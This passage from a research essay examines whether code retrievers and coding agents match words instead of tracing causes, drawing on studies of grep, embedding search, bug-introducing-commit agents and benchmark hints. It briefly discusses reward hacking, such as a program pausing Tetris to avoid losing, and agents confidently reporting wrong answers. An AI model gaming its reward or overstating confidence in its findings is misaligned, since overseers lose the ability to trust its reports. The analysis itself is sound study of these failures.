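Risse and colleagues also examined 300 functions that the three datasets labelled vulnerable. Only 151 were, and confirming each of those required information from outside the function, such as the values other code passes to it. The detectors' input did not include that code, so they could not have traced the cause. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the leading detectors rely on word counts, but they showed that a shortcut was available and that the input did not contain enough information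 for the intended solution.

### How code search learns to match words

Grep matches words by design, and retrievers, the models behind embedding search, appear to learn to do something similar. Developers train them on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a function and its docstring (a short description inside the function). Training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. The docstring of a function called `parse_date` will probably contain the words "parse" and "date", so a retriever can match many such pairs by their shared words without representing what the function computes.

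Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025), in *SACL*, measured how much retrievers depend on this text. They deleted docstrings and comments and replaced names with placeholders such as `func_0`, which leaves the behaviour of the code unchanged. Each query described a small programming task, and the retriever had to rank the function that solves it first. With the code intact, a retriever called GIST-large did so for 98.6% of the tasks in a benchmark called MBPP. Its scores on altered code were much lower, there and on a second benchmark, HumanEval:

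| Change to the code | Right function first, MBPP | Right function first, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Docstrings removed | 62.4% | 98.8% |
| Docstrings removed, functions renamed | 22.0% | 54.3% |
| Docstrings removed, functions and variables renamed | 9.0% | 18.9% |

Removing docstrings had little effect on HumanEval because its queries include the function's first line, including its name. GPT-4o also did worse on altered code when Gupta and colleagues asked it to pick the right function from a list.

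A further experiment on HumanEval disguised only the right function. GIST-large ranked it 288th on average, compared with 87th when every function was disguised. The retriever therefore ranks wrong functions with good descriptions above right ones without them. An agent that relies on such a retriever can be given a well-documented but irrelevant file instead of the one it needs, before it has read any code.

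Some of the loss does not indicate a shortcut, because names and docstrings carry real information, and a human reader would also find the code harder to understand without them. But the altered code still contained information that the retriever did not use. Gupta and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, describe the fully disguised functions. When they included these descriptions in the ranking, the rate at which the correct function ranked first rose from 18.9% to 31.7% on HumanEval and from 9.0% to 18.4% on MBPP.

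Retrievers may have learned the habit from shared words in their training pairs, which Gupta and colleagues call "one possible explanation". One could test this by training two retrievers on the same pairs, with the shared words disguised for one of them, and comparing the results. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), embedding models for ordinary text can also miss small changes of meaning when most of the words stay the same.

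### Agents that answer a neighbouring question

Even when the search tool returns true information, an agent can apply it to the wrong question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look up facts on the web or in a collection of documents. They changed a detail in a question so that it had a different answer. They then let the agent search for an answer to the original question among sources that included documents truthfully answering the changed one. In their example, the original question asks which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture, and the added document names the film that the presenters first announced. They call it lazy grounding when the agent gives the answer to the changed question without checking that the document fits the original.

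They tested three models on four benchmarks, with 100 questions from each. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. On XBench, a benchmark of search questions, the models differed widely:

| Model | Accuracy without the added documents | Accuracy with them | Gave the neighbouring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

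One reason for the difference may be how often Tongyi and Gemini opened the added documents. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 runs of each, and excerpts from the documents appeared in the search results in every run. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, and Gemini in only two.

When given the added documents, Tongyi chose the neighbouring answer on 20.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without them and 41.3% of those it had got wrong. This partly supports the idea that agents fall back on resemblance when they cannot find the real answer. It could also mean that hard questions have neighbours that are easier to confuse with them.

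Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The rate of neighbouring answers fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose by less than two points. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the added documents, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the real one.

None of these agents worked on code, and the three models are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, the error closely resembles accepting the fix for one vulnerability as the fix for another in the same component, because in both cases the evidence is genuine but concerns something else.

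### How far the comparison holds

The shortcut account applies almost unchanged to retrievers, which have a fixed input and learn from pairs that a researcher can inspect. It is also a reason to test agents with counterfactual reruns, which change the cue but keep the right answer the same. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test and showed that true but irrelevant evidence can change an agent's answer, a result that holds regardless of what the agent learned in training.

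The origin of the agent's habit is harder to identify. McCoy and colleagues could count the examples for and against a rule in MNLI, and Zech and colleagues could change how often the hospital predicted the disease. The Favia experiments changed the candidate commits but not the models' training. The models are general-purpose, and no comparable count shows how often the commit that shares words with a vulnerability report is also the fix in their training data. Geirhos and colleagues' definition is hard to apply strictly here because it compares performance on data like the training set with performance on data unlike it. A model that favours matching names may have learned to do so from ordinary code, where names usually describe what they label. It may also be making a reasonable guess from limited evidence.

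Unlike these classifiers, an agent can also gather more evidence. The vulnerability detectors had to judge a function without seeing the code that calls it, but Favia's agent could open any file in the repository. When such an agent relies on a matching name, it has also stopped looking for evidence, and a theory about which features a classifier uses does not explain why it stopped.

Reward during training might encourage an agent to name the best match instead of tracing the cause. Suppose that naming the best match is right 90% of the time and tracing the cause is right 95% of the time. If training rewards only right answers, tracing earns slightly more. If it also penalises long runs, and the penalty for the extra steps outweighs the gain from being right more often, the agent earns more by stopping at the match. Systems trained on rewards do find such loopholes. Geirhos and colleagues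 mention a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. Whether anything like this shaped the agents discussed here is conjecture.

Agents also write out their reasons, unlike classifiers, which might give them some protection against shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that a few worked examples in the prompt did not stop language models from using shortcuts, and proposed step-by-step reasoning as a possible remedy. However, Favia's agent reasoned in writing and still made the errors that Storhaug and colleagues labelled superficial association. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology, that a model should not be credited with a higher ability if a shortcut would explain its performance equally well. By that rule, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that an agent traced the code when a word match would have led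 to the same verdict.

The HANS repair suggests training an agent on many look-alike commits, then testing it on projects and kinds of vulnerability that it had not seen in training. If it improved on those too, the shortcut was probably a learned habit and the agent could already trace causes well enough. If it improved only on the kinds it had trained on, it may have picked up another crude rule, as BERT seems to have done with passive sentences.

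## The view that keyword search is a sound way to work on code

Many people who build coding agents give them grep on purpose. They think it is reasonable for an agent to follow matching words, since programmers do the same in an unfamiliar project and the agent uses a match only to choose what to read next. On this view, Favia's errors came from careless reading, not from how the agent searched. There is good evidence that keyword search finds candidate files and functions, but weaker evidence that the model then judges them well.

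### The case for searching by name

Programmers choose identifiers to tell other people what the code is for. Gupta and colleagues found that retrievers did much worse on code with disguised names, which suggests that the retrievers rely on a shortcut but also shows how much information names normally carry. Identifiers also connect the parts of a program. In the example of the wrong date, the line that calls `now()` has to use the name that `clock.py` gives the function, so a search for that name finds both the function's definition and the call. Such a match is part of the causal link, unlike a match in a comment that happens to mention the time. Keyword search is less reliable when many functions share a name, or when a program builds names as it runs.

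Grep is also fast, and it works in any programming language and on broken code. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* describes a division of labour in which "grep supplies broad candidates, the LLM supplies precision". If that works, a search only needs to return the right code somewhere in its results. Irrelevant matches give the agent more to read, but they don't make its conclusion wrong as long as it reads them critically.

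### Grep against a graph of the code

The same study compared two agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues from Python projects. One was Codex, searching with grep and running OpenAI's GPT-5.1-codex. The other was LocAgent, which builds a graph of the repository and lets the model follow calls, imports and inheritance (the links between a class and the classes it builds on). Each agent had to list the files and functions that needed changing, and an answer counted only if it covered everything the developers had changed. On 274 issues, the results were:

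| | Codex with grep | LocAgent with a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Right file ranked first | 91.2% | 72.6% |
| Right file in the top five | 96.7% | 86.1% |
| All right functions in the top five | 83.2% | 59.5% |
| All right functions in the top ten | 83.6% | 66.4% |

The researchers gave both agents the same model and limits, and they describe the comparison as preliminary. Codex is a commercial product and LocAgent is a research system, so the gap reflects all their differences, including their instructions. The comparison shows that a strong model can find the right code in most of these issues without a graph, but it doesn't show that a graph is a worse source of information than grep.

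The issues in this set are fairly easy, since 84% of them required a change to only one function. On SWE-bench Verified, where 36% of the 500 issues involve several functions, the grep-based agent listed all the right functions in its top five for only 61.9% of issues. On the easier set, counting its top ten functions instead of its top five added only one more issue out of 274 for which it found them all, so the functions it missed were seldom ranked sixth to tenth.

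### Notes that show who calls whom

The researchers found that in some of its misses, the grep-based agent reached the right file but stopped at a line that called a function, without going on to the private function where the fix belonged. It also confused functions with similar names. They do not report how often either error occurred.

Their remedy, CodeAnchor, adds the missing connections to the code as comments. A program analyses the repository without running it, works out which functions call which and which classes inherit from which, and writes the result above each definition. For example, the comment above `_get_locale_dirs` lists three functions that use it: `fetch`, `lang_stats` and `update_catalogs`. The agent searches as before, and its instructions do not mention the comments. In the example of the wrong date, a comment above the export function would list `now()` among the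 functions it calls, so the agent would see where to look next. The researchers used comments because, in a trial on 20 tasks, an agent with an optional call-graph tool mostly ignored it and kept using grep.

With the notes, the share of Lite issues with all the right functions in the top five rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, or six more issues. On Verified, it rose by 1.2 points. The notes made the model's input about 10% longer on Lite.

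The effect on consistency was larger. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 50 Lite issues, and the notes cut the standard deviation between runs from 4.3 points to 2.2. They chose these issues partly because the agent's answers differed with and without the notes, so the benefit may be smaller on a typical set. On Verified, which has larger projects, the drop in variation for individual issues was small enough to be due to chance.

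An issue in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, shows how a note can help. Labels on a grid of plots were wrong, and the fix required changing two functions in the `Grid` class. Without notes, the agent found a private helper function, `_tick_only`, then searched for `Grid __init__`, got 47 matches and missed the right class. With notes, the comment above the helper named both functions. In this case the agent had to trace a function back to its callers, rather than follow a call to the function it invokes.

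However, a call link shows only that one piece of code could affect another. When the agent followed a note, it landed on code that needed changing about 27% of the time. In large projects, the notes could also mislead the agent. Some helper functions are connected to code all over a project, so their names fill the comments, and a grep returns the helpers ahead of the faulty code. The researchers call this "structural distraction". The notes had become another source of keyword matches, and the agent still had to work out which connections mattered for the bug.

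### Finding the commit that introduced a bug

Risse and Böhme, whose agent traced fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, give the most detailed account of grep working well. The standard method for this task, SZZ (2005), takes the lines that a fix removed and looks up which commit last changed each of them. The lookup fails when the fix only adds lines, or when the last change only reformatted them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, found that it directly identifies 57% of 2,272 bug-introducing commits. Another 28% are elsewhere in the history, and for 14% the fix removes no lines.

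Risse and Böhme first built an agent that used binary search for the harder cases. It read the version of the code halfway through the history, judged whether the bug was already there, and repeated this on the remaining half. They then varied how soon the agent could stop halving and choose directly from the remaining commits. It did best with no binary search, scoring an F1 of 0.82 at $0.33 per fix, compared with 0.81 at $0.67 for their default.

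They then gave the agent the whole list of candidates, sometimes more than 1,000 commits, and recorded what it did. On average it ran fewer than three greps and read about ten files. Its search patterns had a median length of 21 characters, and it took most of them from the lines the fix had removed or from the fix's commit message. F1 stayed above 0.80 for lists of up to 1,000 commits and fell to 0.72 for longer ones.

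One fix in the Linux kernel replaced a call to `fsleep()`, which pauses the program, because the kernel must not pause at that point. The agent searched the candidate commits for "fsleep" and found the one that had added the call. The matching text was the defect itself, and the fix had already identified it. Another fix added a check for a missing value related to the function `smc_ib_is_sg_need_sync`. The agent searched for that name and correctly chose the commit that had created the function. But the name alone doesn't establish that the problem was there from the start. If a later commit had first allowed the value to be missing, the same search would still have led to the commit that created the function.

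Risse and Böhme ran several ablations on the earlier version of the agent, the one with binary search, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. With only the fix's message, the agent scored 0.77, slightly more than with only the diff and not far below its full score, so either source alone usually contained enough to search with. The choice of model mattered less than the freedom to search. An older system that followed a fixed sequence of steps scored 0.65 with Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 kernel fixes, against 0.77 for the agent with the same model.

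Risse and Böhme say that the agent may exploit superficial cues, such as matching removed lines, and they do not claim that it understands bugs. They argue that this doesn't undermine their result, because the practical task is to identify the commit that the developers named, and the agent did that better than earlier methods. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it also means that the score doesn't show whether the agent had established a causal link.

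### Confident choices of the wrong neighbour

In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built another agent for this task and looked more closely at its mistakes. Their instructions already asked for causal reasoning. When several commits looked plausible, the agent was to ask "would the bug exist if this commit had not been introduced?", and it had to confirm a direct causal link before answering. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini and had five tools for searching and reading the project's history, none of which ran the code, so it had to answer that question by reading.

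The agent could use keyword search well. In one case, the fix changed a driver for storage hardware, and the lookup of changed lines pointed to a commit that had only reorganised some calls. The agent rightly rejected that commit because the change was mechanical. It then matched names with grep to find where else the project handled the same events, and followed the history of an older function to a commit from four years earlier, in a different file, that had rewritten the event handling.

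Lyu and colleagues also examined 50 of the agent's errors:

| What went wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| Chose a plausible nearby commit and did not trace back to the earliest one | 24 |
| Stopped at a later related commit, such as a follow-up or a reorganisation | 11 |
| Gave no answer | 8 |
| Missed a cause in another file | 5 |
| Not described | 2 |

In 35 of the 50 cases, the agent reached the relevant part of the history but picked the wrong commit. It reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, or 40 of 42 if the eight runs without an answer reported no confidence. A developer could not have caught most of these errors by looking for low confidence. We don't know how often the agent was equally confident when it was right, so these figures don't show how well its confidence predicts correctness in general.

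Not all of the 35 errors are cases of superficial association. An agent may trace a real connection to a commit that changed the faulty logic and fail to notice that the fault is older. But the defenders rely on the model to pick the right candidate from among its neighbours, and most of these errors arose at that step. Asking for a causal check also seems to have helped only a little. When Lyu and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with minimal ones, F1 fell from 0.748 to 0.711 on Linux fixes and rose from 0.815 to 0.828 on other C projects. The minimal instructions also left out all the advice on searching, so the effect of the causal check alone is unknown.

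Shi and colleagues separately tested the two jobs that defenders of keyword search assign to the search and to the model. Their system collects commits from the history of the affected files into a graph, ranks them by a simple rule and lets an agent investigate them. On a set of fixes from GitHub projects, the graph and rule alone scored an F1 of 0.484. A model without tools, which chose from a shorter list by reading commit messages, scored 0.598, and the full system scored 0.779. A wide search therefore helped only when the model could examine the results.

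Weaker models often did this badly. On the same GitHub fixes, three smaller models scored between 0.445 and 0.534, below the 0.631 of a rule that used no model. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models accepting the initial ranking without checking it. Gemma 4 31B, for example, read 1.25 diffs per case, compared with 2.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the five models tested. But Devstral Small 2 read 1.90, close to the 2.14 of the second-best model, and was still among the worst. How well a model understood the diffs must have mattered as well as how many it read.

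### Keyword search against embedding search

Someone can accept searching by resemblance and still doubt that grep is the best way to do it. Xue and colleagues found that keyword search did better on some queries and embedding search on others. Later comparisons have also produced conflicting results, largely because they changed more than the search method.

*SpIDER* (Chaudhari, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods without an agent. Each method received a bug report and returned 20 functions. On the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified, the keyword method BM25 found 38% of the functions that needed changing. An embedding model trained on issues and their fixes found 54%. Another, trained on general code, found 21%, which rose to 43% after further training on 2,000 issues. With the right training, embedding search can therefore clearly beat keyword search. But BM25 searched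 only once, with the whole report as its query, whereas an agent with grep chooses its own terms and tries again.

The same study shows the limits of both methods. In 38% of the Verified issues, even the better embedding model left at least one function that needed changing out of the 500 it ranked most similar to the report. On another set of Python issues, following call links from the top results and filtering them with a language model raised the share of functions found from 42% to 56%. Many of the missing functions did not closely resemble the report but were connected to code that did.

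Embedding search did better with very small agents, too. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* tested models with fewer than two billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Embedding search was better for finding files at every stage of training, but its lead shrank. For one model, on issues in seven languages, it fell from 17 points to 4. After the full training, the same model scored as follows on SWE-bench Lite:

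| F1 on SWE-bench Lite | Grep | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 63.8% | 67.3% |
| Functions | 25.1% | 9.5% |

Exact names may help an agent tell one function from another once it is in the right file. Embedding search was also much less sensitive than grep to the programming language. On languages other than Python, file scores were 2 points lower with embedding search and 15 points lower with grep when the agents were trained on Python alone instead of on all the languages. Small models are presumably bad at guessing the names programmers would use in an unfamiliar language. The study tested larger models only with embedding search, so it's unclear whether they have the same difficulty.

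Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also found a large advantage for embeddings on questions about whole repositories, with agents answering 65.2% correctly using embedding search and 46.2% using grep. But the grep design also handed the search to a second agent, which returned only a short summary, and 41.8% of the grep design's failures occurred at this hand-off. Those failures make up about 22% of all the questions, which is more than the 19-point gap. The delegation could therefore account for the whole difference, although the study did not test grep without it.

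In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result, using long conversation records instead of code. They tested ten combinations of a model and an agent program. Grep beat embedding search in all ten when the results went straight into the prompt. When the program wrote the results to a file for the agent to open, embedding search won in five. This change alone lowered the grep score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex from 93.1% to 55.2%. One of the agent programs also started each run with 15 results from embedding search, so its grep scores don't measure grep alone.

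These comparisons don't support a general preference for either method. A strong model can find most of the code it needs with grep, and embedding search helps more when the model is small or the report's wording differs greatly from the code's.

### Failed runs that reach the right file

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), a study of three agents working on SWE-bench issues, found that between 72% and 81% of failed runs had still identified the right file, so search does not appear to be the agents' main weakness. This strongly supports the defenders' view that keyword search works for finding candidates, although some bug reports already name the faulty file.

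Finding the right file doesn't identify the cause, because the file may contain hundreds of functions. On SWE-bench Verified, the grep-based Codex agent had all the right files in its top three for 86.8% of the issues, but all the right functions in its top five for only 61.9%. For roughly a quarter of the issues, then, it found the right files but missed at least one function that had to change, and better keyword search would do little for those cases.

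The successes also do not show whether the agent traced the fault or matched a name. In the Codex experiments, the researchers turned off editing and testing to isolate the search, so the agent could not change the suspect code and check whether the fault went away. Even its correct answers rested on reading alone. That may be enough for a developer who will examine the function before changing anything. It is riskier when someone acts on the answer directly, for example by recording a commit as the fix for a vulnerability, because a confident wrong answer of the kind Lyu and colleagues found would look the same as a right one.

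## The view that the tests reward keyword matching

Agents that search with grep may find the right file so often partly because the bug reports in the tests already name it. On this view, the fault lies with the benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their tools. If most reports name the faulty file or function, a tool that matches names scores well, and developers have little reason to build one that traces causes. The score also hides the problem, because it measures only whether the tool found the right place, not what evidence it had. There is good evidence that bug reports often contain these names. The evidence that agents fail without them is weaker, and some apparent keyword matching is memory of well-known projects.

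### Bug reports that name the faulty file

The concern is older than language-model agents. *Potential Biases in Bug Localization* (Kochhar, Tian and Lo, 2014) checked whether 1,191 bug reports from three Java projects named the files that developers later changed to fix the bug. Of these, 398 reports (33%) named all of the files, 247 (21%) named some and 546 (46%) named none. For example, a bug reported as `DecompressingEntity` failing to close a data stream was fixed in `DecompressingEntity.java`, but one reported as a problem with "CharFilters" was fixed in `TokenizerChain.java`.

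They then ran a standard keyword-ranking method similar to BM25. Its score, mean average precision, is 1 if the faulty files always come first and falls towards 0 as they slip down the ranking:

| Faulty files named in the report | HTTPClient | Jackrabbit | Lucene-Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.615 | 0.560 | 0.527 |
| Some | 0.349 | 0.373 | 0.338 |
| None | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.197 |

The method did two to three times as well when the bug report named every faulty file. The naming may not explain the whole gap, because a report is more likely to name every faulty file when there is only one, and single-file bugs may be easier to find anyway. Kochhar and colleagues recommended removing reports that name all the faulty files from the tests, because a developer who already has the file names doesn't need a tool to find them.

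Newer benchmarks have the same feature. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the issues in SWE-bench Lite name the file, class or function that the tool is supposed to find. Researchers were still using that benchmark to test localization in July 2026, for example in *IssueExec* (2026).

The share of issues that contain hints depends on what counts as a hint. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked only for file paths and import statements (lines that load code from another file), and found them in 27% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, had people mark the passages that identify where the problem is. Of the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, 18% identified a function, 14% a line and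 5% a file. These counts are lower partly because a report can mention a class in an example without identifying it as the source of the problem.

Some issues contain the fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 251 SWE-bench patches, in which the issue text included the complete solution in 33% of cases. *GREPO* (2026), a newer localization benchmark, leaves out the discussion under each issue because it often contains file paths or a patch. It keeps the reporter's first message, which may also name the file.

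Such hints are realistic, since real users wrote these reports, and an agent that ignored a correct file name would be a worse tool. The objection is that a single score mixes easy cases with hard ones. Publishing separate scores for reports with and without names, as Kochhar and colleagues did, would largely solve this. Xu and colleagues wrote new questions that contain no names to match, rather than splitting SWE-bench Lite this way.

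### Questions without names

The KA-LogicQuery benchmark has 25 questions, each adapted slightly for nine Python projects, for a total of 225. The questions describe code by its structure, such as how deeply its conditions are nested or which errors it raises. One task is to find every function that has more than 15 parameters (inputs) and is not called `__init__`, the standard name for the function that sets up a new object.

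Xu and colleagues tested four existing tools. SweRank uses embedding search and then a language model to reorder the results. Agentless follows fixed steps, narrowing the search from files to functions. LocAgent and CoSIL are agents that search a graph of the code. For three of the tools, there are also scores on 274 issues from SWE-bench Lite:

| Tool | Issues: all right files in top five | Questions: all right files listed | Issues: all right functions in top five | Questions: at least one right function |
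|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweRank (large) | 96.0% | 4.4% | 81.4% | 11.2% |
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.6% | 12.0% | 58.8% | 15.3% |
| LocAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.2% | 22.2% | 73.4% | 40.8% |

CoSIL, with the same Claude model, found at least one right function for 19.4% of the questions.

The two file columns are not quite comparable. An issue in SWE-bench Lite has only 1.15 right locations on average, while a structural question can have many. Most of these tools return about five functions by default, so they could not fully answer a question with ten right answers. The function columns don't have this problem, because finding one right function is easier than finding all of them. The function scores still fell sharply, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the drop.

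### How LogicLoc finds code

Xu and colleagues also built a system for such questions, LogicLoc, which turns each question into a database query. First, a program parses the repository and records facts about it, such as where each function is, how many parameters it has and which functions it calls. A language model then writes a query in Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from recorded ones. In simplified form, the rule for the question about parameters is:

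```
LargeFunction(file, name, line) :-
    function_definition(file, name, line, params),
    params > 15,
    name != "__init__".
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". A program called Soufflé applies the rule to every recorded function. In Astropy, an astronomy library, it found two matches, `convolve_fft` with 19 parameters and `_verify_keywords` with 17. The same rule and facts always give the same result, which is an unranked set because a function either meets the conditions or doesn't. The model then reads the matching code and checks it against the question before answering.

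Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of calls of any length:

```
reaches(f, g) :- calls(f, g).
reaches(f, h) :- calls(f, g), reaches(g, h).
```

In the wrong-date example, these rules would connect the export function to `now()` even if the two had no words in common. They would also connect the function to everything else it calls, so they would show only which code could affect the date.

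LogicLoc's main weakness is that the model may write the wrong rule. The system rejects rules with invalid syntax and corrects some common mistakes. If a rule finds nothing, the system relaxes or removes one condition at a time. If a change produces matches, the system reports that condition to the model as possibly wrong, but it never uses those matches as the answer. If no change produces matches, it treats the empty result as probably correct.

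In a test on 25 of the questions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, LogicLoc found every right function for 20% of them without these checks. The syntax checks and corrections raised that share to 40%, and adding the tests of empty results raised it to 56%. The system still missed at least one function on the other 44%, and Soufflé will run a rule even if it misstates the question.

Across the full benchmark, LogicLoc listed all the right files for 68.4% of the questions and, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found at least one right function for 88.8%. Its large lead on structural questions did not carry over to the ordinary bug reports. There, LogicLoc with the same model found all the right files for 81.0% and all the right functions for 69.0%, both below LocAgent. It returned only about two locations per report, so a developer has less to check.

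### When nothing matches

In a second test, Xu and colleagues altered the questions for one version of one project so that no code met the conditions. The four existing tools returned locations anyway. LogicLoc correctly reported no match for over 70% of the questions, so it still returned a wrong location for up to 30%.

The existing tools return ranked lists by design, so this result doesn't show whether their models could have recognised that nothing matched. The usual benchmarks give developers little reason to let a tool decline. Every issue in SWE-bench has a right answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong or missing one scores 0, guessing never scores worse than declining.

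In practice, a wrong location can waste a developer's time or lead another agent to change working code. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, so the tool should guess only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A benchmark that has neither this kind of penalty nor unanswerable questions can't show whether a tool declines to answer when it should.

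### Other reasons for the drop

Xu and colleagues conclude that existing tools rely on shallow word matching instead of reasoning. The scores are consistent with this, but the task changed too when the names were removed. Given a bug report, a tool has to find the cause of something that went wrong. A function with 16 parameters may have nothing wrong with it, and a tool can find it without tracing an effect to its cause.

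Xu and colleagues argue that an agent that can't follow explicit structural conditions can't follow implicit ones either, so structural reasoning is a precondition for understanding code. This seems doubtful, because a developer could trace the wrong date to `clock.py` and still overlook several functions when counting parameters by eye across a large project. Most developers would write a short script to count them. The four existing tools were built to find the code behind bug reports, and the comparison didn't include a general coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, that could write such a script. Some failures also had a more basic cause, as when LocAgent got stuck in a loop on more than ten questions and returned nothing.

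Agentless, LocAgent and CoSIL also ran on old models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. To build the answer key, Xu and colleagues used much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as agents in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They pooled every location these agents proposed, and two of the researchers checked each one. The newer agents therefore found at least some of the right answers without any names to match, but the study doesn't report how often each agent was right on its own. The key may also lack correct locations that all these agents missed, in which case LogicLoc would have lost points for finding them.

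A better test would keep the same bug and remove only the hint, just as the Favia experiments kept the same agent and changed only the candidates.

### Memory of well-known projects

SWE-bench Verified draws on twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI, a research group, warns that models may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training. If so, an agent could find the faulty file from memory. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue. OpenAI's o3 named a faulty file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. They report that accuracy reached at most 53% on popular projects outside the benchmark.

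The model has no list of files to compare with the issue, so it isn't matching keywords in the usual sense. Unless the issue gives the path, the model has to guess it or recall it from training. A keyword can still prompt that recall. For example, the name `RidgeClassifierCV` points to a particular part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn for anyone who knows the project. The difference matters for a company's private code, where an agent can still match words but can't recall the project from training.

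Liang and colleagues partly controlled for keyword matching by removing the issues that contained a file path or import statement. On the remaining 73% of SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 70%, compared with 76% overall, which implies about 92% on the removed issues. The paths and import statements clearly helped, but they added only six points to the overall score.

Among issues without these hints, o3 scored about 50% on more recent ones from the same projects and 47% on those from projects outside the benchmark. If it mainly remembered how the projects were organised, it should have done much better on the recent issues than on the outside projects. The small difference suggests it remembered particular issues that had circulated widely. But the recent issues may have been harder, and the filter left class and function names in the text.

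They also tested for memory of the fixes. Given the code just before a faulty passage, Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one piece of the developers' fix word for word in 32% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Some of those pieces may have been short enough to guess.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects while keeping their behaviour the same. They replaced names consistently in the code, the file paths and the issue, so that `QuerySet`, for instance, became `LedgerSuite` everywhere. An agent could therefore still match words between the issue and the code, but the names were no longer familiar and often no longer described what the code did. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the agents fixed changed as follows:

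| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

The last column also includes reordering the functions in a file and rewriting the code near the bug. Replacing the names hurt the agents' performance more than any other single change, though they still fixed most of the issues they had fixed before. They also had to search more. On one issue in Django, a web framework, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but arrived at the same fix.

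Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder by applying it to 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4 mini. The model fixed 17.3% of them (19 issues) with or without the disguise, which suggests that it did worse on the older issues in disguise because it had been relying on memory. However, if the disguise had caused the same proportional loss as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would still have fixed 14 or 15 of the newer issues, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

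### Taking the hints out of real bug reports

Bruno and colleagues tested the keyword argument most directly. They chose 65 reports from SWE-bench Verified that contained every main type of information, including where the bug was and how to fix it. They removed one or more types at a time and edited the remaining text so it still made sense. An agent with a command line tried to fix the bug from each version of the report three times with each of three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, for a total of 4,680 runs.

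They report the effects as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a ratio below 1 means that removing the information made success less likely:

| Information removed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the bug | 0.78 | 0.53 to 1.14 |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Location and suggested fix | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.61 |
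| Both, plus steps to reproduce the bug and expected behaviour | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

For an issue that an agent fixed 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.78 would lower the rate to about 65%, and 0.42 would lower it to about 50%. Removing the location alone had no statistically significant effect, although the interval includes a substantial loss. Removing the suggested fix as well clearly lowered the success rate, but the agents didn't collapse as the older tools did on the structural questions.

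Suggested fixes probably helped in large part because they contained the answer. Of the 114 suggestions that Bruno and colleagues compared with the developers' fixes, 68 described the complete solution. Removing a complete suggestion lowered success by 11%, while removing a partial one made no difference.

The experiment may understate how much agents depend on names. It removed statements about where the bug was, but error messages and code examples elsewhere in the report could still contain the name of the relevant class or function. The models may also have memorized these issues and so not needed those statements. A stricter version would remove every identifier that appears in the fix and use issues newer than the model.

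*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested hints that contained only identifier names and found that revealing more names did not consistently raise the number of tasks agents solved.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *DDBench*, a benchmark of 60 real bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run as several processes, often on different computers. They wrote bug reports that describe only the symptoms and removed clues that would give away the answer. On the 31 hardest bugs, ten models fixed 31.0% on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, fixed 51.6%. Six of the models scored 73.8% to 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified but 9.7% to 51.6% on these 31 bugs.

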